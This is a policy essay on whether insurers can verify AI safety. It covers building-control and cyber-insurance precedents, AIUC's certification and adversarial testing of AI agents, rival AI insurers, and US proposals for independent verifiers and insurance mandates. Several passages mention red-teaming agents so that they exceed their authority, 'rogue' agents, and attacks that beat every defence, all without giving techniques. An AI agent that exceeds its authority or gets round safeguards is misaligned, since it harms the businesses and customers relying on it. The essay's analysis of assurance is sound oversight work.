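Owners got less protection if their developer had used the council for building control. In one Financial Ombudsman Service case, a couple had bought a new flat in 2012, and the block later needed work on its cladding and fire safety features. NHBC declined their claim because the council had done the building control, and the managing agent divided the cost among the leaseholders. In a separate ombudsman case, NHBC declined a fire safety claim under the policy's physical damage section because the defects had not yet damaged anything.

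Commercial pressure and weak expertise explain NHBC's failure better than the lack of a financial stake. NHBC had no shareholders demanding dividends, but it still put its relations with developers and manufacturers first. Scottish Construction Now's *Grenfell* reports that the inquiry concluded NHBC had failed to keep building control free of commercial pressure. But council inspectors, who had no warranty claims to pay, also accepted K15. So combining inspection with insurance probably did not cause the failure, though it did not prevent it either.

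Lewis gave the councils' leniency as a reason for NHBC's own, saying that developers could have had the same walls approved elsewhere if NHBC had refused K15. The inquiry proposed to address this choice of inspector by having an independent panel review competition in building control and consider giving the work to a single national body, according to RICS, the surveyors' professional association.

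### Cyber insurers and their questionnaires

Cyber insurance grew after a 2002 California law made companies disclose breaches of personal information, and those disclosures led to lawsuits. In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the market. Officials hoped insurers would learn from claims which protections worked and give discounts to clients that adopted them. They also hoped insurers would update their terms every year, whereas a regulator could take years to change a single rule.

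Schwarcz and Wolff argue that this mostly did not happen. Insurers lacked reliable data because many companies never reported attacks. The data also went out of date quickly because attackers changed their methods when clients improved their defences, whereas the causes of boiler explosions do not change in response to repairs.

The threat of lawsuits made the shortage worse. An insurer that investigates an attack in detail may learn how to prevent the next one, but people suing the client may be able to obtain the report and use it in court. The insurer would then pay more on the current claim. Schwarcz and Wolff say insurers may avoid collecting detailed information for this reason. Their account fits the research Trout cites on insurers' lawyers hiding damaging findings.

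Insurers also struggled to judge a client's security before selling a policy. Most relied on long questionnaires about whether the client encrypted its data, updated its software and used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). A client could truthfully say it used multi-factor authentication and still have old accounts that needed only a password. Finding those accounts took technical staff and time, and an insurer that paid for both had to compete with rivals that only sent a questionnaire.

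Most cyber insurers set premiums mainly by a client's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security might save nothing. Insurers were badly prepared when ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment, surged in 2019 and 2020, and they responded by raising premiums sharply. In 2022 Congress passed a law to make operators of critical infrastructure report cyber incidents, which Schwarcz and Wolff see as an admission that insurers had not gathered the data themselves.

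Insurers' defenders say the ransomware surge did improve some clients' security. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous cyber insurers with making multi-factor authentication normal in industry. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers sometimes required such controls, but say insurers struggled to ensure that clients installed and maintained them properly. CSIS similarly says the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify clients' controls. Companies might also have adopted multi-factor authentication out of fear of ransomware, even without pressure from insurers.

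Unlike Ambac, cyber insurers could misjudge security for years and stay in business. Most of their policies last a year and have strict limits, so an insurer can raise prices after a bad year or stop covering a particular loss. American insurers' cyber losses came to 53 per cent of premiums in 2025, according to state regulators' data reported in *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026). That is the highest ratio since the ransomware surge, but it still leaves room for a profit.

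Insurance also covers only about 1 per cent of the world's economic losses from cyber incidents, according to a study that the regulators cite. An insurer could therefore prevent every loss it would have paid for and still leave most of the harm untouched. Many standard policies exclude or limit cover for losses when fraudsters trick staff into sending money, although chief executives now worry more about cyber-enabled fraud than about ransomware.

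### Whether scanning clients works

Some newer insurers, including Coalition and At-Bay, scan their clients' internet-facing systems during the policy and warn them about weaknesses. These scans can catch flaws discovered after a client has answered the yearly questionnaire. Hinton cites an estimate that the average time attackers take to exploit a software flaw fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to about 10 hours. A scan from outside still misses much of what happens inside a company, such as whether its staff would notice a fraudulent invoice.

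The regulators' figures do not clearly support scanning. At-Bay's loss ratio was 73 per cent in 2025, compared with 53 per cent for the market and 16 per cent for Beazley. One year of loss ratios is weak evidence, since a few large claims can change them a lot. Coalition's average claim fell by 19 per cent to $116,000, but Chubb's average claim from small and midsize companies fell by 34 per cent to $142,000, so Coalition's fall could have had causes that affected the whole market.

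Claim counts can also mislead. American insurers reported 20 per cent more cyber claims in 2025, but the number of policies grew by 33 per cent, so claims per policy fell by about a tenth. Most of the new policies were small add-ons to other business insurance, and these add-ons produce few large claims. Among Chubb's clients with revenue of $1 billion or more, claims fell from about 15 to 10 per 100 policies, while the average claim doubled from $2.2 million to $4.4 million. The average cost per policy therefore rose by a third, from about $330,000 to $440,000.

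A much better test would be to find clients with the same flaw, warn a random half of them, and compare the two groups' losses. Insurers that scan their clients already have most of the data for this. They might be reluctant to leave half unwarned, but they could warn everyone and vary only how hard they push for a repair, for example by threatening some clients with a higher premium. That version would show whether being an insurer adds anything, because a security company that doesn't sell insurance can also scan and warn clients.

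### The attacks of autumn 2026

Attackers using AI tools put cyber insurers under new strain in the autumn of 2026. Most of the 16 security, technology and insurance firms that Reuters surveyed reported steep rises in breaches in October, and many put the increase between 30 and 100 per cent (Satter 2026, *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge*). On 29 October hackers stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. That loss, whether or not insurers bear it, is nearly two-thirds of what American companies paid for cyber insurance in 2025.

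Clients of the insurance broker Marsh reported 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October, compared with 48 in the last two weeks of May, according to Claims Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026). Marsh's head of cyber insurance for the US and Canada attributed a significant number of them to AI. These are incidents, not paid claims, and some will cost less than the client's deductible, so the effect on insurers' losses is still uncertain.

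American cyber insurance rates fell for the eighth quarter in a row at the start of 2026. In September, the rating agency Moody's pointed out that premiums were falling while AI attacks accelerated (Recamara, 2026, *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate*). The regulators had also warned that prices did not yet reflect the new threats. As in the earlier example of a price war, falling prices made it riskier for an insurer to demand better security.

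Cyber insurance prices may now start to rise. Coalition has warned that AI attacks could raise both claims and premiums (Underhill, 2026). Claims Journal reports that the research firm GlobalData expects worldwide cyber premiums to grow by 10 per cent in 2027, up from 6.9 per cent in 2026. Higher prices could pay for better inspection, but insurers also raised prices after the ransomware surge and did not solve the problem of verification.

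Some insurers were already adapting their policies to AI agents by August, according to *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026). Criminals steal the digital keys to companies' AI accounts and use those accounts to run attacks, leaving the companies with the bill. *Criminals Run AI On Stolen Keys. Some Insurers Now Cap The Bill* (Hinton, 2026) reports that several insurers, including QBE, have set lower limits for this loss. A lower limit protects the insurer immediately, whether or not the client looks after its keys any better.

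## How AI evaluation and insurance are combined today

Cyber insurers mostly judged a client's security from a questionnaire. AIUC instead tries to make a client's AI agent misbehave, often thousands of times, before an insurer covers it. The company announced its plans in July 2025 with $15 million from investors (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*). One founder, Rune Kvist, had been Anthropic's first product hire. Another, Rajiv Dattani, had advised insurers at McKinsey and then run operations at METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. By September 2026 AIUC had raised $40 million (Neely, 2026, *AIUC $40m*).

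### One certification from start to finish

If the software vendor that supplies the retailer's refund agent wants to sell it to a bank, the bank might ask for a certificate. AIUC's certification standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 requirements covering privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. AIUC updates it every quarter.

The vendor decides what to submit for certification. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent". The vendor could therefore certify a version that only answers questions and leave out the one that issues refunds, so the bank has to check which model, tools and data the certificate covers. AIUC has since proposed a definition to regulators, but a definition would not stop a vendor from submitting its safest agent.

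AIUC then compares the vendor's safeguards with the standard and quotes a price, which its founders say it can do within 24 hours. After that, AIUC's staff help the vendor fill the gaps, according to *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) by Schellman, the first audit firm AIUC accredited. The founders told The Cognitive Revolution that their largest client needed only a handful of hours from its own engineers. Their smallest client had two or three employees, and AIUC worked closely with them to put the required security measures in place.

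The next step is testing. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, AIUC's July 2026 response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board (an international body of financial regulators), uses a refund agent as an example. The vendor limits which tools the agent can use and how many refunds it can make, records every action, and may require a human to approve sensitive ones. AIUC's testers then try to make the agent exceed its authority. If they succeed, the vendor fixes the problem and the testers try again.

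Finally, an accredited auditor of the vendor's choice examines the evidence. Sensiba, another audit firm with provisional accreditation, says the auditor must review the agent's code, configuration and logs as they are in live use. Schellman says the whole process takes four to eight weeks for most clients.

AIUC reviews the auditor's work and its own test results, then issues a certificate that lasts a year. The vendor also gets a detailed report and a badge for its website and sales material, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, but Zeltser warns that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so the bank has to ask for the latest results. AIUC advises regulators that changes such as a new model, prompt or tool should trigger a fresh assessment. A vendor that changes its model the day after a quarterly test could run the new version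 for three months before the next test.

A certified vendor can buy insurance from AIUC's partner insurers, which base their terms largely on the audit and test results.

| Step | Who does the work | Who earns money from it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the agent and finding gaps | The vendor and AIUC | AIUC, if the vendor signs up |
| Filling the gaps | The vendor, with AIUC's help | AIUC, through its yearly fee |
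| Adversarial testing | AIUC | AIUC, through the same fee |
| Audit of the evidence | An accredited firm that the vendor chooses | The audit firm, presumably paid by the vendor |
| Certificate and quarterly retests | AIUC | AIUC, through the same fee |
| Insurance | A partner insurer | The insurer, through the premium, and AIUC, through commission |

The second and third steps create a conflict of interest. If AIUC's staff recommend a filter to stop the agent inventing refund policies, their colleagues then have to judge whether the filter works. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act stopped American auditors from keeping a client's books for much the same reason. Schellman says it acts only as an assessor, not a consultant, which keeps that conflict out of the final audit. But Schellman depends on the vendor for next year's work and on AIUC for its accreditation.

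AIUC's clients also influence the standard. Dattani said that the companies AIUC certifies suggest new safeguards, as do academics and the large businesses that buy AI agents. The certified companies know what works in practice, but they also have an interest in requirements that they already meet.

Zeltser considers AIUC's combination of roles the most serious problem. Kvist defended the need for outside testing when he told Goldman, "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing, it's independent bodies." But the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars, does not sell insurance to carmakers or charge them for its ratings.

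In October 2026, AIUC launched a certification with the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The AICPA already governs SOC 2, a widely used report on companies' security controls, and could supervise auditors more credibly than AIUC can alone. However, Zeltser notes that SOC 2 auditors have hurt their own credibility by promising clients a "fast and easy" report, so the AICPA's involvement does not by itself stop vendors from shopping for a lenient auditor.

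### Who pays when a certified agent fails

AIUC's founders respond to the comparison with credit-rating agencies by saying that losses on certified agents would directly cost AIUC money. Whether that is true depends on AIUC's contracts with its insurers.

The insurers pay the claims. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), an automated summary of an interview with Kvist, describes the risk as sitting on traditional insurers' balance sheets. Dattani has said that AIUC prefers this arrangement because large insurers can spread AI losses across many other lines of business and raise capital more cheaply. That reason is sensible, but the arrangement leaves AIUC exposed only through its commission and its reputation with insurers.

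The founders say the commission depends on the insurers' profit, but *Why You Should Join The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, an article in a promotional newsletter, describes a commission on premiums, with a possible bonus if claims stay low and sales reach a target. It adds that the commission on premiums typically makes up most of a managing general agent's income.

How much AIUC loses from a large claim depends on how much of its commission is tied to profit. Suppose 100 vendors each pay $50,000 a year for certification and $100,000 for insurance, and AIUC's commission is 25 per cent of premiums. AIUC then earns $5 million from certification and $2.5 million from insurance. Suppose also that one agent causes a $10 million claim, which uses up the year's premiums. If all of the commission depends on profit, AIUC loses $2.5 million, a third of its income. If only a fifth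 does, it loses $500,000, or less than 7 per cent. It keeps the $5 million from certification in both cases.

The newsletter's bonus would also depend partly on how much insurance AIUC sells, which gives AIUC a reason to certify more agents. This could partly offset its incentive to certify only safe ones.

Kvist adds that insurers would stop working with AIUC after heavy losses, which would put it out of business. This may be the stronger pressure, since it threatens the certification income too. But TBPN Digest reports that Kvist expects to lose money at first while AIUC gathers data. If insurers share that expectation, they may tolerate several bad years. They also could not tell from a bad year whether the testing was careless or AI agents were riskier than expected.

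Outsiders cannot check the founders' central claim. AIUC told Goldman in 2025 that it could not yet name its insurance partners. When the voice-AI company ElevenLabs announced the first policy based on an AIUC-1 certificate, in early 2026, it did not name the insurers or give the policy's limit. None of these accounts gives the share of claims AIUC pays, if any, or the formula for its commission. AIUC could settle much of the argument by publishing the percentage of its income that depends on claims and the most it could lose in a year.

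In its response to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC disclosed a commercial interest in the spread of third-party assurance, as it profits when companies buy audits. The disclosure does not mention insurance commission, though AIUC may also profit when companies buy insurance.

The partner insurers, who have the most to lose from a lenient test, could hire someone to repeat a sample of AIUC's tests, as Gujarat's engineers repeated auditors' readings. The repeat tests would need to cover faults that agents share as well as faults in individual agents. ElevenLabs' technology runs more than three million voice agents, and the company says that agents built on its platform start up to 75 per cent of the way to certification. That makes certification cheaper, but one flaw in the shared safeguards could affect many certified agents at once. Losses of this kind ruined bond insurers. AIUC warned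 the Financial Stability Board that relying on a few assessors or testing methods could create "correlated false confidence".

The policies also cover far less than the worst losses AIUC describes. Neely summarises the company's pitch as the danger that a $20 coding agent could cause $200 million of damage. Why You Should Join puts the maximum cover at $50 million. Even with the largest policy, the vendor, its customers or the public would bear the remaining $150 million, and none of it would affect AIUC's commission.

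### What the testing has changed

The best evidence that AIUC improves safety comes from its founders. Kvist said that up to 25 per cent of certain kinds of attack succeed in the first round of testing, and that the failure rate often falls by 90 per cent once the vendor adds safeguards. If typical, that is a large improvement before the agent gets a certificate.

These figures have several weaknesses. Kvist gave the worst starting rates but no average. AIUC chose the attacks, helped with the repairs and measured the result. The interviewer also mentioned research in which human attackers, free to change their methods, got past every defence they faced. A vendor can block the attacks AIUC used in the first round and still be open to ones nobody has tried.

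Kvist accepted that no amount of testing makes a system impossible to break. AIUC runs a few rounds of testing each time and adds new attacks each quarter, and how much it tests depends on how much assurance customers will pay for. This is ordinary commercial practice, but the theory of exposure predicts that an insurer with its own money at stake would instead stop testing when another round cost more than the claims it was likely to prevent, whatever the customer wanted.

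ElevenLabs reports that its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 categories of risk, but not how many they failed. A failure rate of 2.5 per cent, for example, would mean about 146 failed tests. Readers would need the number of failures to judge how safe the agents were, because the total only measures how much testing AIUC did.

Insurers can also learn less about what to charge from test results than the founders suggest. Dattani described the results as a substitute for claims history that insurers can feed into their pricing models. But the yearly loss depends on how many attacks an agent faces as well as the share that succeed, and testing cannot show how often criminals will attack. If 2.5 per cent of attacks succeed, a refund agent that faces 400 attacks a year will fail ten times, and one that faces 40,000 will fail 1,000 times.

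Even if the repairs are as good as Kvist says, they are hard to attribute to insurance. Vendors mostly want certificates because large customers ask for them, and a security firm that sold no insurance could run the same tests and demand the same repairs. Why You Should Join says that riskier systems must be repaired before they can be insured. None of the public accounts describes a vendor that had already earned its certificate and then fixed something else because an underwriter insisted, which would be more useful evidence of insurance's effect.

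They don't report any refused certificates or paid claims either. The number of refusals would be the simplest way to check the fear that AIUC passes everyone. A low number would not prove that AIUC is lenient, because it helps clients until they are ready to pass, and some probably give up before then. AIUC could publish how many vendors started the process, how many dropped out after testing, and how many serious faults remained when it issued each certificate.

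When asked whether everyone would need insurance, Dattani said he thought almost every valuable use of AI needs an outside test, but only the riskier uses need insurance. If he is right, many of AIUC's clients will buy certificates without insurance, and AIUC will have no claims at stake when it tests them.

### Competitors that test less or carry more

Armilla, a Canadian company founded in 2020, also assesses AI systems and arranges insurance for them. Lloyd's describes it in *Armilla AI* as the first managing general agent and Lloyd's coverholder to deal only in AI liability. According to AgentInsured's *Armilla and the Lloyd's Coverholder Model*, a coverholder can issue policies on behalf of syndicates, the groups of investors that do business in the Lloyd's insurance market, and the syndicates pay the claims. InsureYourAgent's *Does My Business Insurance Cover AI Errors?* (2026) reports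 that the insurer Chaucer is Armilla's underwriter and that Armilla raised its limit to $25 million per client in January 2026. AgentInsured and InsureYourAgent are anonymous websites, so these details need some caution.

Armilla is therefore more open than AIUC about whose money is at risk, but otherwise looks much the same. It does both the assessment and the underwriting, other companies pay the claims, and its own share of any loss is not public.

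The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, paying when a system does worse than its maker promised. If a vendor guarantees that a program will catch 95 per cent of fraudulent payments and it catches only 85 per cent, the insurer compensates the customer. Performance risk is much easier to assess than general liability, because both sides agree on the measure in advance and can test the program against past payments. Munich Re also has a large balance sheet, so its assessors' mistakes can cost it far more than a commission. After eight years, it should have enough experience to show whether insured systems fail less often than similar uninsured ones.

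InsureYourAgent reports that in March 2026 HSB, the boiler insurer owned by Munich Re, launched AI liability insurance for small and medium-sized businesses, sold through other insurers. HSB once charged even its smallest boiler clients enough to pay for an inspection. Doing the same for AI would be difficult because a small shop's premium is unlikely to cover an AIUC certification, which costs at least five figures.

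Other insurers compete by asking less of the client. Testudo, which uses data on AI lawsuits to set prices, criticises its rivals' "invasive integration approach", according to Insurance Times. Its chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, said Testudo can quote a price the same day because it does not need to connect to a client's systems. Klaimee offers evaluation, certification and liability insurance together in under 24 hours, according to Y Combinator's launch announcement, *Klaimee insures your AI agents*.

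| Firm | What it does before offering cover | Who carries the claims | Reported maximum cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC | Adversarial tests and an outside audit, over four to eight weeks | Partner insurers, not named | $50 million |
| Armilla | Assesses the AI system | Lloyd's syndicates, with Chaucer named as underwriter | $25 million |
| Testudo | Studies lawsuits, without connecting to the client's systems | Insurers including a Lloyd's syndicate run by Apollo | $9.25 million |
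| Klaimee | Evaluates and certifies the agent, in under 24 hours | Not stated | Not stated |

The limit for Testudo comes from AgentInsured's *The 2026 AI Liability Insurance Market Map* (2026).

Competition from faster certifiers could weaken testing. Suppose a bank will accept any certificate that comes with insurance. A vendor selling it an AI refund agent can spend two months with AIUC and pay for repairs, or spend a day with a faster rival and close the sale. The bank cannot easily tell how much testing is behind each certificate, so AIUC would have to persuade buyers that its tests are worth waiting for, or shorten them. The insurers behind the quicker policies may still make money if they keep coverage limits low and charge enough, as cyber insurers did for years without learning much about their clients' security.

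Testudo's approach may still be a reasonable way to price a small policy, because records of lawsuits show what has cost companies money, which red teaming can't show. But an insurer that doesn't examine the agent can't tell the vendor what to fix.

### What general insurers leave out

Many businesses do not know whether their ordinary insurance covers AI. AIUC's founders said in their interview that most policies did not mention AI and that insurers had not included the risk in their prices. An insurer that has not noticed the risk will not inspect or test the AI system, but may still have to pay if it fails.

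Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for AI claims, according to a Financial Times report cited by S&P Global. According to Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan of the law firm Slaughter and May, Berkley has applied an "absolute" exclusion to its policies for company directors, professional mistakes, and the managers of pension and benefit plans. The exclusion removes cover for any claim that involves the use, development or deployment of AI. An accountant who relied on a chatbot for one wrong figure might have no cover for any part of the resulting claim.

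AgentInsured's *Lloyd's London Market AI Insurance Capacity 2026* (2026) reports that Beazley and QBE cap payouts for AI losses at about 10 per cent of a cyber policy's total cover. A client with $5 million of cyber cover would have about $500,000 for a failure involving AI.

CSIS describes insurance as the most important de facto regulator of American AI deployment, and says it now regulates "by withdrawal". It cites an assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, that generative AI fails three of the nine usual criteria for an insurable risk and strains five more. The most basic problem is that insurers cannot see which models their clients use, what they use them for or how they control them. An AIUC audit would supply much of that information for one agent, but would not reveal the other AI tools that the same company's staff use every day.

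The actuary Li, in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, adds two difficulties that continue after a policy is sold. Agents do not always behave the same way twice, and they often leave too little of a record to show what they did and why. AIUC-1 could directly help insurers with the second difficulty, because vendors who follow it log each action an agent takes. The founders also suggest policies that pay a fixed sum when an agent does something specific, such as issuing a refund above its limit, so that nobody has to wait for a court to determine the cause.

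Some insurers are adding AI cover while others withdraw it. The specialist insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to its intellectual property policy in September 2026, as part of changes it had announced in June (Recamara 2026, *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy*). AgentInsured counted at least twelve insurers or programmes offering substantial AI liability cover by April. The legal researcher Afroze, in *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*, finds the specialist products still immature and not widely available. Exclusions by general insurers probably help firms like AIUC, because companies that lose AI cover from their ordinary policies have to look for it elsewhere.

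Specialist policies also have gaps. According to Why You Should Join, AIUC's partners cover losses from invented answers, leaked data, intellectual property infringement, harmful or defamatory output, and mistaken actions such as wrong refunds. But clients buy cover only for the three to five risks that worry them most, TBPN Digest reports. If the refund agent's vendor insures only against wrong refunds and leaked data, the insurer doesn't pay when the agent gives customers dangerous medical advice.

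AIUC-1 covers more than the insurance does. It includes tests of whether a product could help people carry out cyberattacks, although Kvist said that few individual buyers worry much about this and some might think the tests excessive. AIUC included them because a single disaster could damage the whole industry. Its commission gives it little reason to run such tests, so the decision is a small piece of evidence that assessors sometimes look for harms they would not have to pay for.

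### Evaluators that sell no insurance

METR, where Dattani used to work, has evaluated models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their release, according to Goldman. It has no insurance claims to pay if it misjudges a developer.

Such an evaluator's main reason to be rigorous is probably its reputation, which would suffer if others found serious faults it had missed. A non-profit also has no certification fee or premium to lose by reaching an unwelcome conclusion, although it still needs its funders' support.

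Reputation is a weaker incentive when outsiders cannot check the work. If an evaluator relies on confidential data that it leaves out of its report, few people outside the developer could find a mistake in how it used the data.

An insurer might also have to keep such data confidential, but outsiders could infer its judgement from its prices. If it doubled the premium after seeing the evidence, they would know that something had worried it. Ronen hoped the price of financial statement insurance would work in a similar way. Under the same restriction, an evaluator that sells no insurance could publish only its conclusion and ask people to trust it.

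An evaluator with no insurance business, such as METR, can also study dangers that no policy covers, and can choose questions because they matter to the public. An insurer that wanted to limit its losses over a one-year policy would look at mistaken refunds, leaked data and lawsuits.

Such evaluators depend on developers for access, which is their weakness. Brundage and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors of the most capable models need both independence from the developer and deep, secure access to non-public information. Changing who pays the auditor would not provide that access. An insurer can refuse to cover a developer that withholds information, but this works only if the developer wants the cover.

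### Why frontier developers are a different kind of client

AIUC began with companies that build products on other firms' models, partly because those companies are too small to make large promises to customers on their own. Kvist added that they promise more than the makers of general chatbots do. A general chatbot comes with a warning that it makes mistakes, while the maker of a customer-service agent may promise to resolve a certain share of complaints. The founders eventually want to certify frontier models and data centres, and said that data centres would need their own standard. They want to start by covering losses in the millions and work up to tens of billions as insurers gain confidence.

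A frontier developer's losses can already exceed any cover available on this market. S&P Global reports that Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors who had accused it of pirating about half a million books. That is 30 times AIUC's reported maximum cover and 60 times Armilla's. Testing the finished model for bad behaviour would not have prevented the loss, which arose from how the company obtained its training data. An underwriter would have had to examine the company's records and ask where the books came from.

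AIUC would also have conflicts of interest to manage if it certified Anthropic. Kvist used to work there, an Anthropic co-founder invested in AIUC, and AIUC's founders said that Anthropic's deputy head of information security was deeply involved in shaping the standard. These ties don't imply that AIUC would be lenient, but it would find it much harder to refuse a developer worth many times more than itself, whose staff helped write the standard, than a vendor with three employees.

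## Proposals to make insurers the verifiers of frontier AI developers

A start-up that needs AIUC's certificate to win customers must accept its tests, but a frontier developer can usually refuse an assessor it dislikes or hire another. American lawmakers and academics have proposed several ways to reduce that freedom. They disagree about whether an insurer should choose the assessor, carry out the assessment itself or only read the results.

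### Verifiers that developers choose

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private body that a government licenses to certify AI developers. The government sets the safety goals, and the IVOs devise the tests and compete for clients. Weil traces the idea to the scholar Gillian Hadfield, who calls it a regulatory market, and to Dean Ball. The non-profit Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation.

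The most detailed bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which six members from both parties introduced on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It was still in committee in September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

The bill would require each of the largest developers to retain an IVO. These are companies that, over three years, earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. At least every six months, the IVO would judge whether the developer adequately controls catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The IVO would send its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, and the developer would have to publish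 a redacted copy within 30 days.

The developer would choose its own IVO. To deter leniency, the Commerce Department would revoke an IVO's licence if the models it verified proved too dangerous, unless the IVO had found the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Weil doubts that this would work, because officials would need technical expertise to second-guess IVOs reliably, and the main reason for using IVOs is that officials lack that expertise.

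The bill would also remove almost all of an IVO's liability. Victims of a catastrophe could sue it only for death or serious physical injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. This is probably meant to persuade firms to become IVOs, since one mistake could otherwise bankrupt them. But a careless IVO would risk only its licence and reputation, and would not have to compensate victims.

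Whether an insurer could be an IVO depends on regulations that have not yet been written. An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry. A general insurer that also covers banks and factories might meet this requirement, but a mutual owned by AI developers probably would not. AIUC might also fail because it earns its income from AI companies, although an IVO funded by developers' fees raises the same doubt. The bill has a stricter rule for a separate yearly audit of whether developers follow their own safety plans. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and an insurer that would pay the developer's claims arguably has such an interest.

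The immunity clause covers all claims for loss from a catastrophic risk in a model the IVO assessed. If an insurer were licensed as the IVO, the clause, read literally, might let it refuse to pay on its own policy. Congress presumably does not intend that, but it would have to add an exception.

California's SB 813, which failed this session, would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of an accredited private body. Weil objects that such protection discourages developers from taking precautions that the standards do not require. If a $5 million repair would prevent $50 million of harm but the standards do not require it, a protected developer saves no money by making the repair.

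Connecticut has gone further than Congress or California. Its governor signed a broad AI law on 27 May 2026, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. An analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) describes a pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers and a policy institute then evaluates the results. As of June, the department had not yet approved any, according to BABL AI, which audits AI systems.

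Connecticut requires verifiers to have a conflict-of-interest policy, and an insurer could meet that requirement. But a developer sued for injury or property damage can use its verifier's certificate as evidence. If the verifier also insured the developer, the certificate could help defeat claims that the verifier would otherwise have to pay. The verifier would therefore have a financial reason to certify leniently, at least after selling the insurance.

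### Weil's insurance mandate

Weil would keep verification private but have insurers, rather than IVOs, assess frontier developers. Developers would have to carry liability insurance, and the government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims. Policies would last a year and cover everything a developer does. A new frontier training run or a decision to publish a model's weights would prompt the insurer to reassess the risk. Insurers would charge more for systems that are hard to evaluate, which Weil describes as a tax on opacity.

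This design requires insurers to have enough money at stake, but they don't have to do any testing themselves. Congress could achieve much of this design by amending the FRONTIER Act so that the developer's insurer hires the IVO. The same specialists could then run the same tests for a client that has to pay if the specialists are wrong.

The mandate depends on courts holding developers liable. If courts blame the company that used the model, the developer's insurer pays nothing and has little reason to inspect. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent prefers existing liability law to new rules. But there are few precedents on who is responsible for a rogue agent or how careful developers have to be. Congress could settle these questions in the law that required the insurance.

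Insurers also have to be willing to sell the coverage. According to CSIS, OpenAI could reportedly buy only about $300 million of it. Trout, after talking to insurers, expects the market to fail somewhere above $500 million. The property losses that would concern IVOs under the FRONTIER Act start at $1 billion, so voluntary coverage would run out before losses reached that level.

Weil concedes that insurance does little about extreme catastrophes, for which an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. For example, a developer with a $500 million policy might have a 2 per cent chance each year of an accident costing $500 million and a one in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion.

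| Event | Average yearly cost to the insurer | Average yearly cost to society |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million accident | $10 million | $10 million |
| $1 trillion catastrophe | $50,000 | $100 million |

An insurer has as much reason as society to prevent ordinary accidents, but almost no reason to prevent a catastrophe. Weil answers that many precautions reduce both risks. Better containment, protection against theft of the model and monitoring of agents would all prevent ordinary claims too. That is plausible for security, but less so for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, because the insurer may see no small claims that would alert it to the danger.

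Weil would therefore require insurers to disclose their assessments and would hold them liable for false ones. Liability would deter lying more than excessive optimism, because an insurer that honestly judged a catastrophe to be ten times less likely than it was may not have made a false statement. Even if it had, it could not pay for a trillion dollars of harm.

He would also let courts award punitive damages after near misses. If the practice behind a $5 million accident had carried a one in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, a court could add $1 billion to the damages, which a large developer could pay. The court would need a credible estimate of that chance, but the two sides' experts would probably disagree by a factor of 100.

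Finally, Weil would keep public oversight for the risks that premiums do not reflect. This weakens his claim that the government could run the scheme without AI expertise, because officials would need to understand frontier models to oversee catastrophic risks, even if they don't need to in order to check an insurer's capital.

### Who pays beyond the policy limit

One way to cover very large losses is to make developers pay for each other's disasters. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the operators of all licensed American reactors can owe money after an accident at any one of them. Suppose an AI catastrophe costs $500 billion and the developer responsible can pay $200 billion. If four rivals split the rest, each owes $75 billion. A rival that thinks such a catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year then faces an expected cost of $75 million a year, which gives it a reason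 to ask what the other developer is doing.

One such proposal, published on Oxford Law Blogs, predicts that developers would monitor each other and might form mutual insurers, as many of the largest American law firms have. Developers could not easily monitor each other, since none wants a competitor's engineers examining its unreleased models. A developer that caused a disaster would also lose no more under the proposal than it would without it, because it would be bankrupt in both cases.

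Governments can cover part of insurers' losses. After the attacks of September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, many stopped covering terrorism or limited their cover. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act had the government share extreme losses, with a cap of $100 billion a year. A similar backstop for AI would make cover easier to buy, but it would reduce the insurer's exposure. If the government paid 80 per cent of the part of each claim above $500 million, an insurer with a $2 billion policy could lose at most $800 million on a single claim. Trout warns that a badly designed backstop would create severe moral hazard. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop for catastrophic AI losses but introduce it in stages.

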